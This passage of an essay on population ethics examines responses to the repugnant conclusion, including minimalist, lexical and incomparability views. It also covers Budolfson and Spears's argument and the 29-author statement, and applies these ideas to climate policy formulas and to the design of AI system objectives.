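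Many people reject the repugnant conclusion because it gives up excellent lives, and for them a theory on which such lives add no value is no improvement. A minimalist view also implies that adding a wonderful life with a single headache in it makes the world slightly worse, other things being equal.

Ajantaival's stronger option gives unbearable suffering absolute priority over milder suffering, so no amount of relief from milder suffering can justify it. This blocks the exchange in the example if the lives at −100 are unbearable and the people in the base suffer only mildly. But the view would still accept any amount of barely bearable suffering to prevent one case of unbearable suffering, and if the line between them is sharp, the difference at that line could be very small. Ajantaival answers that the line can be a range, with priority only for clearly unbearable suffering over clearly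 bearable suffering.

### Views that rank some goods above others

Lexical views also use absolute priority, but they apply it to goods, so that enough of a higher good is worth more than any amount of a lower one. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, develops a lexical theory that still adds up welfare across people. He explains the basic idea with a simple version in which each life has two scores, one for important goods such as friendship or knowledge and one for trivial goods such as mild pleasures. This version ranks outcomes by their total important score and uses the trivial total only to break ties, just as a dictionary compares words' second letters only if the first letters match.

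Suppose each of ten excellent lives scores (10, 50) and each drab life scores (0, 1). The excellent lives total (100, 500). A million drab lives total (0, 1,000,000) and still rank lower, as would any larger number of them. Ordinary numbers are different, because enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number. This is called the Archimedean property, so lexical views are also called non-Archimedean. Both proofs represent a life's welfare by one ordinary number, so they do not apply to Nebel's theory.

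Budolfson and Spears object that lexical views also imply repugnant trade-offs. In their example, one person enjoys some opera and fine dining while many others have plenty of muzak and potatoes. They argue that, on a lexical view, it would be better if the first person had one more minute of opera and everyone else had nothing but severe intestinal pain for their whole lives.

This works only if severe pain counts as trivial. Nebel gives horrible lives a negative score for important goods, so enough pain would outweigh the extra minute. But a milder case remains, in which any number of people live in constant slight discomfort so that one person can hear a little more opera. Nebel finds the simple ordering too extreme and revises it.

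A further difficulty is that important goods might come in very small amounts. If each person in the base could gain 0.01 of an important good, a large enough base would again justify the terrible lives. The 2018 paper similarly argues, in a passage Ajantaival quotes, that "because lexical views still must aggregate across people, they remain subject to repugnance". Nebel replies that some important goods, such as living autonomously, may be all-or-nothing, and that a life with even a little of certain other goods would have to be quite good overall.

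Lexical views also face a dilemma about small differences. Lives can be arranged in a long series from excellent to barely worth living, each only slightly worse than the last. If enough lives at each stage were always better than any given number at the stage before, transitivity would lead to the repugnant conclusion. So at some stage, either no number of the slightly worse lives is better than a certain number of the lives before them, or the two kinds are often impossible to compare. Both options are uncomfortable, but the total view has a similar break at zero, since enough lives at welfare 0.01 can outweigh any amount of misery, while no number of lives at −0.01 can outweigh any. The dilemma is therefore a weak reason to prefer the total view.

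### A fourth category of value

Another proposal is that a life can be "undistinguished" rather than good, bad or neutral, which means that it cannot be compared with a neutral thing. Undistinguished lives fall in a range of welfare levels between good lives and bad ones. Adding such a life to a population makes it neither better nor worse, nor leaves it equally good. One population is better than another only if it is better according to every critical level in the range.

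Suppose the range of critical levels runs from −20 to 20, and compare the earlier populations A (10 people at 100) and Z (2,000 people at 1). With a critical level of 20, A is better because its total is 800 and Z's is −38,000. With a critical level of −20, Z is better because its total is 42,000 and A's is 1,200. The two populations are therefore incomparable, and adding more people at 1 never makes Z better than A. Enough lives just above 20 would be better than A, but defenders of the proposal reply that this is not repugnant, because such lives are far better than any bad life.

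The theory is incomplete, so neither Theorem 1 nor Proposition 1 applies to it, but it still implies the extended conclusion. Suppose ten terrible lives replace ten excellent ones and each person in the base gains 0.01. Both worlds have the same number of people, so the critical level cancels out wherever it lies in the range. The world with the terrible lives is therefore better at every critical level once the base exceeds 200,000 people, just as it is under the total view.

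## What follows for choosing a theory, in policy and in AI?

Budolfson and Spears draw a conclusion about method from their proofs, namely that philosophers should stop requiring a theory of population ethics to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Every plausible theory implies the repugnant conclusion in some form.
2. At least one plausible theory is acceptable.
3. So a theory can be acceptable even though it implies the repugnant conclusion in some form.

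The inference is valid, but the usual requirement is that a theory avoid Parfit's form of the conclusion, and several theories do. For their argument to cover that requirement, Budolfson and Spears also need their claim that if a restricted conclusion disqualifies a theory, the matching unrestricted one does too.

A skeptic could deny the second step. The impossibility theorems seem to show that our considered moral beliefs contradict one another, as Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) explain in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* If a justified theory has to be consistent with all of those beliefs, no theory is justified. But anyone still looking for a theory has to assume that this pessimism is wrong.

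The coauthors Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears disagree about the lesson. Arrhenius rejects a requirement to avoid the unrestricted conclusion because it rules out too many theories at once. Budolfson and Spears think we should also reject Parfit's original requirement. Both sides accept that a test is useless if every theory fails it, so their dispute is about the conditional claim.

### Can theories still differ in how repugnant they are?

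Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that implying the repugnant conclusion cannot disqualify a theory outright. We can still compare theories on this point, since one might imply repugnant conclusions less often than another, or milder ones, or only in cases that matter less.

Budolfson and Spears's partial answer is that the average view has repugnant implications in some cases where the total view does not, so neither theory is better in every case. One of them could still have worse implications overall.

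That comparison is difficult because there are infinitely many possible populations. Critics can't simply count bad verdicts, so they need some way to decide which cases matter most. If realistic cases matter most, Parfit's comparison counts for much less, because nobody will ever choose between two whole worlds with no shared past. Critics can say more if severity matters most, and Ajantaival defends minimalist views on this ground. The argument is therefore compatible with treating repugnance as one consideration among several.

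The argument also leaves room for theories other than total utilitarianism. Budolfson and Spears distinguish their position from that of philosophers such as Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hold that the repugnant conclusion is true and that we should accept it. Budolfson and Spears claim only that it is a mistake to reject a theory for implying the repugnant conclusion. The total view still gains the most, because the repugnant conclusion was the main objection to it. The average view gains little, because it still implies the Sadistic Conclusion and the new proofs remove its best-known advantage.

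### The statement by 29 authors

In 2021, 29 researchers, most of them philosophers and economists, published a joint statement in *Utilitas*, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues). They agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that the number of plausible principles implying it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They also agree that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive.

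The statement explicitly leaves open whether avoiding the repugnant conclusion is *desirable*, so a signatory can still count the conclusion against a theory that implies it. The statement also does not endorse total utilitarianism. Two signatories, Asheim and Zuber, designed rank-discounted utilitarianism partly to avoid the conclusion.

The statement lists several arguments, whereas the theorem derives its claims from a fixed set of axioms. Each signatory accepts at least one of the arguments, while some reject others. One is that our intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable, or that we imagine lives barely worth living as worse than they are. Another is that nobody can define "a life worth living" without first choosing a theory. A third appeals to person-affecting views. If a drab life is the best that each person in the large population could have had, such a view may give no reason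 to prefer a smaller population of different people. The proofs by Budolfson and Spears are one of these arguments, so a reader who rejects their broader definition of repugnance could still sign.

In an online discussion, some readers who agreed with the statement complained that it offered little new argument and relied on the standing of its signatories. They pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field and that 30 equally prominent researchers might have signed a statement saying the opposite. Others worried that academics would use such statements to promote their own research areas, or that junior researchers would feel pressure to avoid the topic.

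Spears replied that the statement is a substantive position as well as a call for less attention to the topic. He added that population ethics has always included both economists and philosophers, and that joint statements are common in interdisciplinary fields such as climate research. He also said that career incentives affect all academic publishing.

His reply justifies publishing the statement, but the critics are right that the signatures are weak evidence for its claims. Budolfson and Spears were among its four leaders, according to *Mark Budolfson leads 29-author statement on the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021), a notice from CPLB, a Rutgers research center, so the statement is not an independent check on their work. It is more useful for showing that people with very different theories have their own reasons to drop the requirement.

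### Testing a policy under many theories

Governments can't wait for philosophers to agree. Budolfson and Spears propose that policy analysts treat population ethics as they already treat other disputed values. Climate economists, for example, run their models with different rates for discounting future welfare and check whether the recommended policy changes. For population ethics, the analyst would vary two numbers in the formula

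value = (ū − c) × n^α.

Here n is the number of people, ū is their equally distributed equivalent (for a utilitarian, their average welfare), and c is a critical level of zero or more. The exponent α sets how much population size matters. When c is zero, α = 0 gives the average view and α = 1 gives the total view.

The table applies the formula to three invented climate policies, with c at zero and n in billions. The last column gives the average when the population also includes 100 billion past people with an average welfare of 10.

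| Policy | Future people | Average welfare | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Average including the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow emissions cuts | 10 billion | 45 | 45 | 142 | 450 | 13.2 |
| Fast cuts | 11 billion | 50 | 50 | 166 | 550 | 14.0 |
| Fast cuts, fewer births | 9 billion | 52 | 52 | 156 | 468 | 13.5 |

Fast cuts beat slow cuts at every α, because they lead to more people and better lives. Budolfson and Spears think real climate policy is probably like this. Climate damage is likely to lower average welfare and may also shrink the future population, so cutting emissions quickly is better on both the average and total views. If the ideal pace on both views is faster than politics allows, then the fastest feasible cuts are the best option on both. Economists call this a corner solution, because the best option lies at the edge of what is possible. Budolfson and Spears cite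 Noah Scovronick and colleagues, who calculated in 2017 that the best policy on either view was more ambitious than what governments were pursuing.

If only future people count, the average view prefers the third policy to the second, and the total view does not. The ranking switches at an α of about 0.2, or about 0.91 if c is 40. But axiologies rank whole populations, including everyone who has already lived. In the last column, the average view also prefers the larger population, because adding people who are better off than their ancestors raises the average across history. Budolfson and Spears therefore argue that average and total utilitarians disagree less about population growth than textbooks suggest. Their argument depends on future lives being better than past ones, and the two views may still disagree about how large the population should be.

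Budolfson and Spears also doubt that policies to lower birth rates could do much for the climate. Even if birth and death rates had immediately moved to levels that eventually stabilize the population, there would be about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10 percent lower. So climate policy depends less on judgments about population size than it first appears.

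Hurka's and Ng's variable-value views avoid Parfit's conclusion by capping the weight they give to the number of people. In the formula, n^α grows without limit whenever α is above zero. With α at 0.5 and c at zero, just over 100,000 people at welfare 1 count as better than ten people at 100. An analyst who varies α between 0 and 1 is therefore mostly comparing theories that imply the conclusion, and would need another formula to test the views designed to avoid it.

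Two theories can imply the same best policy and still differ on how good the alternatives are. Arrhenius and colleagues point out that a politician with limited influence may have to trade climate policy against health care, and then needs to know how much worse 95 percent decarbonization is than 100 percent. The average and total views can imply very different answers. Their implications for wild animals may also differ, because natural selection tends to keep the average welfare of a species within a narrow range while its numbers rise and fall.

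Stawasz and Bressler (2025) argue in *Valuing statistical absences?* that cost-benefit analysis cannot avoid population ethics, because a policy that prevents early deaths also allows some survivors to have children who would otherwise never have existed. Leaving those children out of the calculation gives their lives a value of zero, which the total view rejects. This is a good reason to use the method Budolfson and Spears propose, but it also casts doubt on their claim that uncertainty about population ethics poses no important problem for policy.

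Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, start instead from an imagined planner who compares far-future populations in which nobody has yet been conceived. They show that three simple conditions lead to a ranking that gives each position in life a number and adds the numbers up. The sum could represent the total view, or a critical-level view if some lives worth living get negative numbers. If a theory no longer has to avoid the repugnant conclusion, the choice between theories has to depend more on conditions like these.

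### Objectives for AI systems

Researchers have applied population ethics to AI because some systems may make or guide decisions about who lives and how well. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) gives the example of software that allocates doctors' time and so has to trade off the length and quality of different people's lives. He argues that high-stakes systems should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. His main evidence is two of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems. Each shows that a set of attractive requirements produces a cycle, in which every population in a series must be better than the one before it, and the first must be better than the final one. He adds that learning the objective from human feedback would not help, because people's choices contain the same conflicts.

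Eckersley suggests making the objective uncertain instead. A system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. It would have to leave at least two pairs in the cycle unranked, because transitivity would settle a single one. Alternatively, the system could assign each comparison a probability of being right. The comparisons in a cycle cannot all be right, so their chances of being wrong must add up to at least 100 percent. With four comparisons, at least one must have a 25 percent or greater chance of being wrong.

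Both theorems require a theory to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and the total view meets all their other requirements. Eckersley does not cite Budolfson and Spears, so applying their argument to his is an inference beyond both works. If Budolfson and Spears are right, these theorems no longer show that every complete ranking is unacceptable, and a system could satisfy the remaining requirements with certainty. The same applies to Arrhenius's later theorems that rely on the very repugnant conclusion, since the total view implies that conclusion too.

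Some other impossibility results would remain. Arrow's theorem, about combining voters' rankings, does not involve population size, though Eckersley thinks its assumptions may not apply to AI systems. He also mentions results about fairness in automated decisions, and expects similar conflicts between welfare, freedom and knowledge. His best remaining argument does not rely on a theorem. He says it would be irresponsible to simply accept one of the unwelcome conclusions while people disagree so deeply about which to accept. Budolfson and Spears do not show which theory is true, so that disagreement is still a reason for caution.

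However, uncertainty would not remove the repugnance. Eckersley cites as a possible model Broome's view that the neutral level is vague, but theories with a range of critical levels still imply the extended very repugnant conclusion.

AI could also make very large populations a real possibility. Arrhenius and colleagues consider a theory that follows the total view up to some maximum realistic population and lets the value of extra people level off beyond it. This can avoid Parfit's conclusion, which requires populations of unlimited size. But they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a superintelligent AI could create 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. If the maximum is set that high and an excellent life is 100 times as good as a drab one, 10⁵⁸ drab lives are still better than any number of excellent lives below 10⁵⁶.

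In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) asks what utilitarians should say about populations of insects, microbes or AI systems that have less welfare than humans individually but more in total. Utilitarianism implies that creating them could be better than creating humans, other things being equal. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in principle, though he expects practical limits, such as our not knowing how to give insects good lives. He mentions that one could instead reject the total view.

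The argument from base populations suggests that adopting the average view would not reliably avoid the repugnant conclusion. Suppose 1,000 trillion animals already exist with an average welfare of zero, and we can add either 10 billion humans with a welfare of 100 each or digital minds with a welfare of 0.01 each. On the average view, adding the digital minds is better once there are more than about 111 trillion of them. This assumes that the minds are sentient and that we can measure their welfare on the same scale as ours, and people can reasonably dispute both.

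Sebo also describes another problem, "Pascal's bugging", in which a vast population matters most even though each member is very unlikely to be sentient. That result depends on how we treat tiny probabilities, which Budolfson and Spears's proofs do not address. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that certain ethical principles would require a "radical deprioritization" of humanity, and note that some may find this absurd enough to reject the principles. Budolfson and Spears give a reason to check whether the alternatives have similar implications before rejecting them.
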